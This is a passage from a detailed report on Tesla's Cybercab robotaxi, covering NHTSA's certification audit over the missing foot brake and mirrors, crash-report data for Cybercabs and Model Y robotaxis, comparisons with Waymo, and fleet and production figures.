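Request 9 covers anything that indicates the cars do not comply, including tests that Tesla dismissed as invalid or did not count as tests. Suppose a Cybercab took 74 metres to stop in a brake test with a limit of 70, and engineers threw out the run because they blamed a faulty sensor. Tesla would still have to hand over the result, even if the engineers were right. Without this request, the company could have sent only results from tests the cars passed.

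#### Standards that Tesla considers inapplicable

In Request 10, NHTSA asked Tesla to identify any standard, or part of one, that the regulations apply to passenger cars but that Tesla contends does not apply to the Cybercab. The agency gave an example of a possible reason, that a standard was written with human drivers in mind and not cars that drive themselves. Tesla had not yet publicly made that argument.

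Tesla also had to state whether its certification depends on that argument. Otherwise, a company could claim both that a standard does not apply and that the car meets it anyway, without committing itself to either position.

#### Mirrors, turn signals and the foot brake

Several of NHTSA's requests can be answered by looking at the car. The agency asked whether it has an inside mirror and an outside mirror "of unit magnification", meaning flat mirrors that show objects at their true size. The agency also asked where the car displays the selected gear and whether its turn signals cancel when a steering wheel turns back.

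In Request 19, NHTSA quoted the brake standard, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and asked Tesla to explain in detail how the Cybercab satisfies it. According to Carscoops, the agency also reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify a car to this provision unless it has a foot-operated service brake. NHTSA had taken the same position in 2020. Elsewhere in the order, the agency asked how the cars can comply without an exemption.

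Lambert concluded that NHTSA was asking Tesla to defend a certification the agency suspects "can't be defended". That is a fair reading of the brake pedal question, because NHTSA stated its own answer along with it, but it goes too far for the order as a whole, since many of the requests are open questions.

### A reply of one public sentence

Tesla asked for eight more weeks, which would have moved the deadline to 25 November, but NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported on 6 November that the public version of the response contains only the sentence "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Tesla presumably defended its certification, but the public file does not confirm that.

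Tesla has reasonable grounds for withholding some of the material, because competitors would learn a lot from its test data, expansion plans and braking system details. Its reasons for keeping the whole reply secret are much less clear. NHTSA also asked for a photograph of a label that is on every car, and asked whether the car has outside mirrors. Tesla already tells firefighters in its emergency guide that there are no side mirrors.

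In July 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla about its new Robotaxi service, including the size of the fleet. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its answers then too, and NHTSA had no public version to release, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

NHTSA can read Tesla's confidential answers, so confidentiality should not weaken the audit. But engineers, rival companies and safety groups cannot check Tesla's reasoning while the fleet grows. NHTSA decides whether to grant a company's request for confidential treatment, so it could still release part of the reply. The legal argument would be the most useful part, and Tesla would find it harder to claim trade secrecy for an interpretation of a public regulation than for a brake design.

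NHTSA had announced no finding by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), and there was no sign of one by early December. The agency opened a separate case on 9 October, after someone petitioned it about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers the Model Y and the Cybercab. The case concerns how the software drives, so its outcome will not determine whether Tesla certified the Cybercab properly.

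### Arguments Tesla may have made

Since Tesla's reasoning is secret, the three arguments below are only possibilities. Tesla may have used different ones for different standards, or something else. It needs a good argument for every applicable requirement, because the certificate covers all of them and failing one makes the car noncompliant.

#### A standard does not apply without a driver

Lambert considers this Tesla's likely defence. The brake standard requires a foot control so that a driver can stop the car, but a Cybercab has no driver, and a pedal that nobody is supposed to press would not make it safer. NHTSA has conceded much of this by calling such requirements pointless barriers to innovation. In 2022 it also accepted that terms such as "driver's seat" make no sense in a car without driver controls.

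The text of the regulations is a serious problem for this argument. Each standard lists the types of vehicle it covers, and the brake standard covers passenger cars. That category depends on the kind of vehicle and how many people it carries, not on who drives it. The foot control requirement has no exception for software. NHTSA also said in 2020 that automated driving does not make any standard inapplicable, and it rejected a similar argument from Zoox.

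The current proposals also suggest that the pedal requirement applies to driverless cars, since NHTSA would otherwise have had no need to write an exception for them. Agencies do sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it, as Tesla could argue, but NHTSA has described the brake proposal as removing a requirement.

The argument works better for rules whose wording is open to interpretation, such as those on labelling controls or on displays in the driver's view. It does not satisfy a rule that requires a foot control or a mirror.

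A court might give more weight to the purpose of the standard than NHTSA does. But if a manufacturer could disregard any requirement that seemed pointless for its design, NHTSA would lose much of its control over the standards, and a company that was right about the brake pedal might wrongly leave out something else.

#### Removable controls count

Under this argument, Tesla would attach a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors to the Cybercab, certify it in that form, and then take them off before the car carried passengers. The standards do not obviously require a pedal to be permanent, so Tesla could claim that the certificate was true when it signed it.

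The ban on making safety equipment inoperative seems aimed at exactly this kind of removal. It exempts cars that nobody is expected to use while the equipment is inoperative, but Tesla would be removing the controls so that people could use the car without them.

Tesla might answer that removing a part designed to come off does not make it inoperative. Federal law does not stop Jeep Wrangler owners from taking off the doors, along with the mirrors mounted on them. But the ban covers manufacturers and not private owners. Tesla could try having its Robotaxi subsidiary remove the controls as the cars' owner, but NHTSA would probably see little difference between Tesla and a company Tesla controls.

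The argument has another problem if Tesla attached the controls only to some cars. Certification covers each vehicle, so a pedal on one Cybercab does not help another that left the factory without one. If a Cybercab did leave the factory with a pedal, Tesla has to explain why it was removed. The argument would still explain why NHTSA asked about temporary controls so often.

#### Tesla met the tests by other means

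This argument has the most support from NHTSA. Under NHTSA's 2020 notice on certification, manufacturers do not have to follow the agency's test procedures. If Tesla ran careful tests of its own, it can probably justify its certification on stopping distance and stability control.

The same notice rules out using the argument for the pedal, because the pedal, like the mirrors, is required equipment.

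The car seems unlikely to have a hidden foot control, a possibility Rivers raised. Such a control could meet the standard, which does not describe what it must look like, but NHTSA has written that the cars lack a permanently attached brake pedal, and the ways to stop the car that Tesla describes to riders are on the screen, the ceiling and the door. A foot switch could also let passengers brake by accident, which the design is partly meant to prevent.

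Tesla probably has a sound case on many of the standards. But on the foot brake and the mirrors, each of these arguments conflicts with the regulation, the Safety Act or NHTSA's published reading of them. Tesla's confidential reply may contain a better argument, but little in the public record suggests that it does.

### How the audit could end

If Tesla persuades NHTSA, the agency could close the audit without action, and Tesla could then build as many Cybercabs as it liked. This would be awkward for NHTSA, because Zoox would have accepted an annual cap, monthly reports and a ban on selling its cars for an exemption it may not have needed, and other companies would start leaving out pedals too. NHTSA therefore seems unlikely to endorse Tesla's position on the foot brake rule while it is still rewriting that rule.

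#### A recall

If NHTSA concludes that the car does not comply, it can seek a recall and eventually order one. In 2025, Tesla recalled vehicles whose parking lights were brighter than Standard No. 108 allows and corrected them with a free over-the-air software update, according to NHTSA (2025). A similar update could fix some faults in a Cybercab, such as a missing gear display, but not a missing pedal or mirror.

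Tesla could presumably add the missing equipment, since it has already driven Cybercabs with electronic pedals. But the car would then be a two-seat taxi with a brake pedal in front of one passenger, which Tesla designed it to avoid. The ban on putting noncomplying cars into service might hurt Tesla even more, because it would stop the fleet from growing until the company had a solution.

A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall if the violation is "inconsequential" to safety. Tesla has used this procedure before, in a petition about Standard No. 108 (Federal Register, 2026). The procedure looks promising for a violation involving a pedal that NHTSA itself wants to make optional, but the U.S. Code lets NHTSA excuse a company only from notifying owners and fixing the cars. In a notice about a petition from Ford, NHTSA explained that any such relief would cover only cars that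 Ford no longer controlled when Ford determined that they did not comply.

That would be of little use to Tesla, which owns its taxis. Moravy said in October that the company aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, and Musk said most would remain company-owned. The procedure might help with the few Tesla had sold, but it would not allow the company to put more noncomplying cars into service.

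#### A penalty

NHTSA could also seek a fine for the certification. The Safety Act counts each vehicle as a separate violation, with the same maximum amounts as for failing to answer the order. For the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list in late November, the fine could be up to about $31 million. The total is capped at $139 million, which it would reach at about 5,000 cars. Spread over a year's production at full capacity, the maximum fine is about $1,100 a car, so a fine alone would be a weak deterrent.

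Tesla could avoid or reduce a fine by showing that it took reasonable care. Its years of talks with NHTSA might help if Tesla explained its legal theory and the agency raised no objection. But Tesla had more warning than Zoox did in 2022, because by September 2026 it could read NHTSA's position on the foot brake and see how the Zoox investigation had gone.

#### An exemption

Zoox ended its dispute by applying for an exemption, after what Axios described as a standoff of about two years. Tesla could do the same. Its fleet was still below the 2,500-car limit in November, so the limit would not be a problem at first, and NHTSA can now extend an exemption to cars that a company has already built.

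If Tesla needed an exemption later, it would have to accept the annual cap, and NHTSA might forbid it to sell the cars to customers, as it did with Zoox. A temporary demonstration exemption could come sooner, but Tesla would have to stop charging fares if NHTSA imposed the same terms as it did on Zoox.

Tesla's answer on temporary controls could also weaken a request for an exemption. Under the legal ground that Zoox used, a company must show that complying would prevent it from selling the vehicle. WardsAuto suggested that Tesla could cite the cabin space that a steering wheel and pedals would take up. That argument would be less convincing if Tesla had just told NHTSA, in answer to Request 5, that a person can attach the controls and drive the car. The ground for low-emission vehicles would avoid this problem.

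#### A change in the rules

Axios described Tesla as betting that its interpretation will survive, or that Washington will change the rules before the disagreement matters. Betting on a rule change makes some sense. NHTSA wants to drop most of the requirements at issue, and a dispute as long as the one it had with Zoox could outlast the current brake standard. In the meantime, Tesla can expand its service, unlike a company that waits for the new rules.

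New rules would let Tesla certify future Cybercabs without any of the arguments above, if NHTSA also dealt with mirrors. They would not automatically apply to the cars already on the road, because a Cybercab built in September 2026 has to meet the standards in force at that time.

NHTSA would then have to decide whether to make Tesla add pedals to old Cybercabs while identical new ones left the factory without them. Requiring that would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The agency could instead grant an exemption for the older cars, or close the audit without acting. Closing the audit would be simpler, but other manufacturers would learn that they can ignore a standard if they expect NHTSA to repeal it. An exemption with conditions, perhaps alongside a fine, would resolve the older cars' status without rewarding Tesla for acting before the rule changed.

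## What the crash and incident record shows

The certification audit concerns the Cybercab's equipment. The best public evidence of how well the car drives is the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. By mid-November 2026, these reports covered eight Cybercab crashes. In four of them, software was driving with no human driver on board, and all four seem to have happened at walking or jogging pace.

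Tesla's other cars have longer crash and incident records, but those records can't simply be used in place of the Cybercab's, because a Model Y robotaxi is a different car and a customer's Tesla has a person at the wheel.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was engaged during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. People often grab the wheel when they see trouble coming, so a crash still counts if the driver took over a moment before the impact.

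For a driverless car, the company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or led to a tow. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report any damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. It must therefore report a robotaxi that scrapes a pole while reversing, but may not have to report one that another driver taps lightly at a red light.

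The reporting rules for Level 2 cars are much narrower than those for robotaxis. Tesla has to report a customer's crash only if it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. It does not have to report a customer's car scraping a pole. Comparing the raw crash totals therefore makes the robotaxis look worse than they are.

NHTSA, like SAE International, classifies a prototype by what the finished product is meant to do. This is probably why minor crashes of Cybercabs with steering wheels appear in the data.

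Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, so the agency publishes crash counts rather than rates. It also warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. For these reasons the reports are a poor basis for ranking companies, though they are useful for finding faults.

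A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific words that need protection. For most of a year, Tesla withheld the whole account of every robotaxi crash, arguing that competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress. It was the only operator of automated cars to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

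Tesla released all 17 accounts in May 2026. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September, so Tesla has published at least some newer ones. For customers' cars, however, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal records still limit what the public can learn about the deaths in these crashes.

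### The latest counts

The Cybercab figures below come from *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The other figures come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla that uses NHTSA data.

| Cars | Person watching the road | Reported crashes | Miles driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercab, driverless | None at the controls | 4 by mid-November 2026 | No separate figure |
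| Cybercab with a steering wheel | Human driver | 4 by mid-November 2026 | No separate figure |
| Robotaxi service, monitored | Safety monitor | 19 since July 2025 | No separate figure |
| Robotaxi service, driverless | None on board | 24 from May to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million through September |
| Customers' cars | Driver at the wheel | 950 with airbags deployed, January to September 2026 | Not comparable |

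The driverless Robotaxi row covers mostly Model Ys, since Cybercabs joined the service only in September. It may include some of the four driverless Cybercab crashes, so adding the rows could count those crashes twice.

### Eight Cybercab crashes

The four driverless crashes appear to be the low-speed ones that Loynds describes. In one, a Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 miles an hour. In two others, cars hit a Cybercab, once in a parking lot and once from behind in traffic. In the fourth, a Cybercab crossed a sidewalk at 3 miles an hour and dropped off the kerb.

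Other drivers probably caused two of these crashes. The sidewalk crash is the most worrying, even though it was the slowest in which the car was moving, because pedestrians expect to be safe on sidewalks. One case isn't enough to tell how often the software makes that mistake, or whether it would have stopped for a person.

The other four Cybercabs had a steering wheel and a human supervisor. They crashed in Austin; Lehi, Utah; Tampa; and Philadelphia. The Lehi car hit an SUV at 11 miles an hour. One of the four was apparently in a crash with a passenger car at 53 miles an hour, and the federal report lists injuries as "unknown".

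Accounts of the injuries conflict. Loynds describes a Cybercab crash in Austin at 5 miles an hour that sent someone to hospital with a minor injury, but does not make clear whether the car had a human driver. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report, says both injury crashes happened during high-speed runs with a test driver. Five miles an hour is not high speed, so at least one account has a detail wrong. The car in the hospital case was probably supervised, because Motorhead counted only one driverless crash through September that sent someone to hospital, and it matches a Model Y crash in Dallas.

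The count of eight may already be out of date. In early October someone posted photographs of a Cybercab in Philadelphia that had lost its driver-side door panel. *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that nobody has established who was at fault. Loynds mentions two incidents in the Philadelphia area but lists only one Philadelphia crash among the eight.

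Without the Cybercab's mileage, these records can't be used to calculate its crash rate. Four crashes would be a bad result over 50,000 miles but a very good one over 5 million.

### Model Y robotaxis

The 17 accounts that Tesla released cover July 2025 to March 2026. Every car was a Model Y in Austin with a safety monitor on board. In nine of the 17, another road user or an animal ran into the Tesla or moved into its path. In six of those nine, the Tesla was standing still. For example, a city bus sideswiped one at a red light, and a pedicab clipped the mirror of another.

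In the other eight, the Tesla hit something that wasn't moving: a fence, a metal chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck, a construction barricade and, twice, a kerb. One of the kerb cases followed a punctured tyre. Remote employees were driving when the cars hit the fence and the barricade, and the software was driving in the other six. Those six all happened at 18 miles an hour or less and damaged only property, but they suggest that the software had trouble judging the space around the car, especially in reverse. Electrek suggested that radar or ultrasonic sensors might have helped. However, Waymo's cars do use radar, and CBS News reported that the company recalled more than 1,200 of them in 2025 because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

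Tesla began removing monitors in January 2026, and the first driverless crashes in the data happened in May. There were three a month through July, nine in August and six in September. One rider in Dallas reported seeking medical care after a Model Y drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour.

The available mileage suggests that Tesla's driverless cars crashed less often per mile in August and September than before, although Motorhead concludes that robotaxi crashes grew faster than miles. Tesla told investors in July that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised. If the total was nearly 2 million by the end of September, the cars drove about 1.6 million miles in little more than two months. The nine crashes by the end of July work out at roughly one per 42,000 miles, and the 15 in August and September at roughly one per 107,000.

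The dates do not line up exactly because Tesla gave its figure before the end of July. But even if all three July crashes are counted in the later period, the crash rate fell from about one per 63,000 miles to one per 90,000. There are too few crashes to be confident that the software improved, but they don't show that it got worse.

### Remote employees who crashed the car

The crash reports show that Tesla's staff steer the cars remotely rather than only suggesting a path, a point that the company's guides for emergency workers left unclear. In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote employee took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another robotaxi drove into a barricade at 9 miles an hour.

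Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says a monitor was behind the wheel both times. That is consistent with January but probably wrong for July 2025, when Tesla's Austin monitors still sat in the passenger seat.

Electrek (2026) reported in July that a third such crash had followed in Houston, and Motorhead had found five by November. Motorhead also reviewed more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021 and found none in which a remote employee was driving.

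Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision. This is because companies file these reports only when there is a crash, so takeovers that ended safely would not appear. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of takeovers end in a crash.

Although there are only five crashes, they show that the cars tend to get stuck in awkward places, which a remote driver sees through cameras and with a delay.

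According to Motorhead, the takeovers raise questions about Tesla's claim that the cars are Level 4 but don't disqualify them, which seems right. In four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not proceed before the employee took control. Employees taking over moving cars to keep them safe would point to Level 3, but the reports don't describe that.

Tesla reported its driving system as engaged in all five crashes, although a person was driving. This may be correct under NHTSA's definition if the software had been on within the 30 seconds before the crash, but the data fields alone can be misleading. In two of the five reports, Tesla left the remote driver out of the field for who was driving and mentioned one only in the written account.

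### Customers' cars and Tesla's safety figures

Tesla advertises that cars using its supervised Full Self-Driving software have about one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. That figure measures the software and a person working together. If the software starts to run a red light and the owner brakes in time, the mile counts as a safe one. Even if the figure is accurate, it may be of little use in judging a Cybercab, which has no owner to brake.

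The mix of roads also affects crash rates. City streets made up 42% of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 safety report, up from 36% a year earlier, according to Motorhead. A driver who has three crashes per million miles in the city and one per million on highways would average 2.2 per million if 60% of the miles were in the city. At 42%, the same driver would average 1.84, or 16% fewer, without driving any better. The road mix alone can't account for a ninefold difference, but Tesla has other advantages in the comparison. Its cars are newer than the average American car, and owners can choose to drive themselves when conditions look difficult.

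Motorhead argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes that happen with the software engaged, and cites the federal data. Tesla reported 414 airbag crashes off the highway and 536 on it in the first nine months of 2026, increases of 186% and 160% over the previous year. Use of the software also grew, so these increases overstate any decline in safety. Motorhead maintains that crashes still grew faster than miles driven, and that Tesla's own reports show the decline in safety.

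The most serious crashes in Tesla's record involve customers' cars. In November Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal American crashes in which Tesla had reported that Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, its more basic driver-assistance system, was engaged. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and the accounts that might explain the cause are redacted.

### Austin's log

By early September 2026, the City of Austin had logged ten incidents or complaints involving Tesla's automated cars. City staff classified seven of them as safety concerns, according to Axios. Besides the report of a car running a flashing red light, people complained that a Tesla had failed to yield at a crosswalk and that one had driven the wrong way on a street the city had temporarily made one-way. On 2 September, a pedestrian on South Congress Avenue reported that an empty Robotaxi had come so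 close that they thought it would hit them.

Nearly all the entries in the log probably concern Model Ys. Axios dates the log from the start of Cybercab testing in June 2025, but that month was the start of the Robotaxi service, which used Model Ys. Paid Cybercab rides began only around the time the log reached ten entries.

The city log's ten entries in about 15 months don't reliably measure how often something goes wrong. Tesla had reported 17 crashes in Austin to NHTSA by March, and most people who see a robotaxi make a mistake won't think of calling the city. The log is more useful for near-misses and traffic violations, which companies don't have to report to NHTSA unless they end in a crash.

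### Federal investigations

On 5 September 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations of Tesla's driving software and crash reporting, according to Condon. They mainly concern customers' cars, but Tesla developed the robotaxi software from the software in those cars.

One NHTSA investigation covers crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. As part of it, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter in May 2025, a month before the Robotaxi service opened, titled *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025). NHTSA asked how the robotaxis would handle such conditions, including when visibility drops during a ride. It also asked whether Tesla planned to drive vehicles that did not fully comply with federal safety standards, and whether Tesla would seek exemptions. These last two questions concern the Cybercab's central legal problem, and NHTSA asked them 16 months before the Cybercab's launch.

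NHTSA is also investigating traffic violations by Teslas. By December 2025 it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports of the cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes or going straight from turn-only lanes, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It is examining whether the software obeys signals and signs, and whether it warns the driver in time to step in. A warning would not help in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so the software has to respond to signals correctly without a driver's help. The complaints in Austin about a flashing red light and a one-way street describe similar errors in cars that Tesla classes as Level 4.

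The last of the three is an audit of late crash reports. NHTSA found numerous cases in which Tesla had reported a crash several months or more after it happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), sent that October, asked about system outages and faulty communication equipment in the cars, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla's answer was due on 21 November 2025.

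This audit matters for the counts above because the totals for August and September could rise if Tesla is still reporting some crashes late. Long delays are less likely for robotaxis than for customers' cars, because Tesla runs the robotaxis itself and has staff watching them.

NHTSA is also considering the petition about robotaxis speeding in school zones. The evidence so far is limited to one complaint and three social media posts, with no crashes, according to NHTSA.

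### Comparisons with human drivers and Waymo

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's first 14 robotaxi crashes, over an estimated 800,000 miles, with two crash rates for human drivers. Tesla's own safety report gives one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers, and by that figure the robotaxis crashed about four times as often. Fortune also used a rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which it attributed to NHTSA and which would make the robotaxis' crash rate nearly nine times the human one.

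Neither multiple is reliable, because the two crash counts cover different kinds of events. A figure near 500,000 miles probably covers only crashes that police recorded. Tesla had to tell NHTSA when a pedicab clipped a robotaxi's mirror, but few drivers would call the police about that. The mileage estimate also started from paid miles, which leave out the distance a robotaxi drives empty between rides. Both problems make the robotaxis look worse, while the monitors make them look better because they may have prevented crashes that would have happened in a driverless car.

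A fair comparison between companies needs to count the same kind of crash for each, because a company could look better or worse just by choosing which kind to count. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to CBS News, the child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6. The crash belongs in a count of injured pedestrians, but it would probably not appear in a count of airbag deployments.

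Streets with many junctions and pedestrians produce more crashes per mile than highways do, so the crash rate of a robotaxi in central Austin needs to be compared with a baseline from similar streets. The baseline also needs to match the time of day, because crash rates vary with that too. Tesla at first ended Cybercab rides at 11 p.m. and later went to round-the-clock service, so its more recent miles include more driving in the dark.

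Which human drivers to compare robotaxis with depends partly on the question. An average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers is the right baseline for judging whether robotaxis would make the roads safer overall. A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard to meet and closer to what paying passengers expect.

Waymo's published safety studies try to deal with these problems by comparing its cars' rates of specific outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments, with those of human drivers in the same areas. They report far fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars. Waymo researchers helped write the studies, which is a reason for outsiders to check the choice of baseline, but the studies rest on tens of millions of driverless miles. Tesla's nearly 2 million miles are enough to study scrapes and minor collisions, but too few to match Waymo's evidence on serious injuries.

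Comparing the raw totals of crash reports would be misleading. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 60 times as many as Tesla has for its robotaxis, mostly because Waymo has been driving for longer and with far more cars.

### What a year without a serious crash would show

Tesla had 45 Cybercabs on the Texas list just before the launch. Suppose each drove 100 miles a day for a year without a serious crash. Together they would cover about 1.64 million miles (45 × 100 × 365).

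The true rate of serious crashes could still be well above zero, because the cars might have been lucky. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. The 95% upper bound, the highest rate that reasonably fits a record of no serious crashes, is therefore about 3 ÷ 1.64 million miles, or 1.8 serious crashes per million miles.

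A year without serious crashes would be good evidence against a rate of five per million miles, but it could not show whether the rate was one per million or one per 10 million.

A year of driving by the 45 cars would show almost nothing about the risk of death. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the 45 cars would average 0.02 deaths in the year, with a 98% chance of none. If the Cybercab were ten times as deadly, the chance of a year without a death would still be 82%. Even at a hundred times the national rate, it would be 14%.

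The cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to bring the upper bound on their death rate down to the national rate. That would take 45 cars around 150 years. The 1,107 Cybercabs on the list in late November could do it in a little over six years if all were working. But Tesla would have replaced the software many times by then, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

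Minor crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. The 45 cars would have about seven in the year at Tesla's figure for human drivers, one per 229,000 miles, and about 29 at the Robotaxi service's early rate of one per 57,000. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large, so one year of Cybercab mileage, published alongside the crash reports, could be enough to distinguish the two rates.

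## From tests to paid rides: fleet, production and costs

The Cybercab fleet soon grew beyond 45 cars. Tesla sent dozens of the cars onto Austin's streets on 3 September 2026, ABC News reported, and had more than a thousand on the Texas list twelve weeks later. It is much less clear whether the rides make money.

### The launch

Jewiss (2026), in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, described the launch event as more like an employee celebration with a short keynote than a product unveiling. According to Wilson (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab launches as autonomous Robotaxi*, Tesla opened the rides to the public immediately, but only in a geofenced part of Austin (an area with boundaries set in software).

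Tesla presented the cars as fully autonomous, but it does not appear to have disclosed whether employees followed any of them in other vehicles. Employees reportedly followed some of its Model Ys this way after the company began removing monitors in January.

In a Pew Research Center survey in February, seven in ten U.S. adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car, and only 23% were at least somewhat comfortable. There is probably still enough demand for a few hundred two-seat cars in a city of about a million people, but this discomfort would be a bigger problem for a company that wanted to sell rides in a million cars.

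### Austin, then Dallas

By 11 October Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs serving Austin, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026). IT之家 reported that the Texas list reached 573 in late October and stayed there until 17 November, when Tesla added 200 in one day. Tesla evidently registers the cars in batches, so two weeks without new registrations does not mean that production has stopped.

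On the October earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, promised to start the service in Dallas in November. In mid-November a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot, with more on a car transporter nearby. As of 19 November, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, but Kothari reported that month that the car had become available in Dallas.

Tesla's Model Ys had already driven 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October, more than in any other city except Austin.

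Tesla's total driverless mileage across all cities grew eightfold in a quarter, to nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. That is about 17% a week, well above the 10% Musk mentioned in July. Model Ys drove most of those miles, because the Cybercab was in service for only the last four weeks of the quarter.

Tesla expanded its driverless service before finishing the software. In July it opened service in three Florida cities while its robotaxis were running early builds of version V15. Elluswamy told investors that month that completing V15 would help Tesla sustain its growth. By early December there was no sign that anyone had halted the Cybercab service, although the federal audit could still limit how many cars Tesla adds.

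### Waymo's lead

Waymo drives about 50 million autonomous miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Tesla's driverless cars drove roughly 1.75 million in the third quarter, so Waymo covered nearly 30 times the distance.

At 10% growth a week, Tesla would reach Waymo's present pace in about eight months. But few companies keep growing that fast once they need thousands of cars and places to charge and clean them, and Waymo is expanding too. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had recently borrowed, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds that Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten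 weeks.

Electrek put Waymo's volume at roughly 500,000 paid rides a week in the summer, with a target of one million by the end of the year. In California, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to figures from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo also operates in more places. It served 15 American metropolitan areas by October and was preparing for another dozen, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026).

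In Austin, the two companies' fleets are much closer in size. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 300 cars there at the start of September. Tesla passed 300 Cybercabs in the city about five weeks later and also had Model Ys there, so its Austin fleet may now be larger.

Tesla's lead on the Texas list is weak evidence that it has more cars in service, because Hale found that riders had logged fewer than half of its listed Cybercabs by late November. Waymo may also list cars before they enter service. The state listed 1,321 Waymo cars in November, but the Bloomberg estimate suggests that only about 500 were in service across Texas in September.

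### How many Cybercabs Tesla builds

Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed the Cybercab in "Pilot Production" and gave no capacity. Three months later, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that production had begun and gave an installed capacity of more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, but warned that this was not the current production rate.

Tesla does not report Cybercab output separately, but it could have built at most 7,004 in the third quarter. It built 464,391 vehicles in total, of which 457,387 were Model 3s and Model Ys, and the other 7,004 covered all remaining models, including the Cybertruck pickup. Even 7,004 Cybercabs would have used less than a quarter of the production line's capacity.

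The true figure was almost certainly far lower. Hogan wrote in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* in October that Tesla had produced a few hundred Cybercabs. Between September and late November, Tesla added about 12 cars a day to the Texas list. That rate would come to about 4,500 a year, less than 4% of capacity.

Battery limits don't convincingly explain the Cybercab's low production, although Tesla blames them for holding back its car production overall, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Reports Four-Year High in Passenger-Vehicle Backlog; Cites Battery Limits* (2026) reported. Building 125,000 Cybercabs a year, at 47.6 kilowatt-hours each, would take about 6 gigawatt-hours of cells, and Tesla puts the capacity of its Texas cell plant at more than 40. Other models need those cells too, and Tesla is also short of capacity to assemble cells into packs, but a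 few thousand small packs would be a tiny part of its output.

Elluswamy gave a better explanation in July, when he told investors that Tesla had set its Cybercab production targets to roughly match the expected growth in driverless miles. Tesla has little reason to build taxis faster than it can use them.

#### The "unboxed" method

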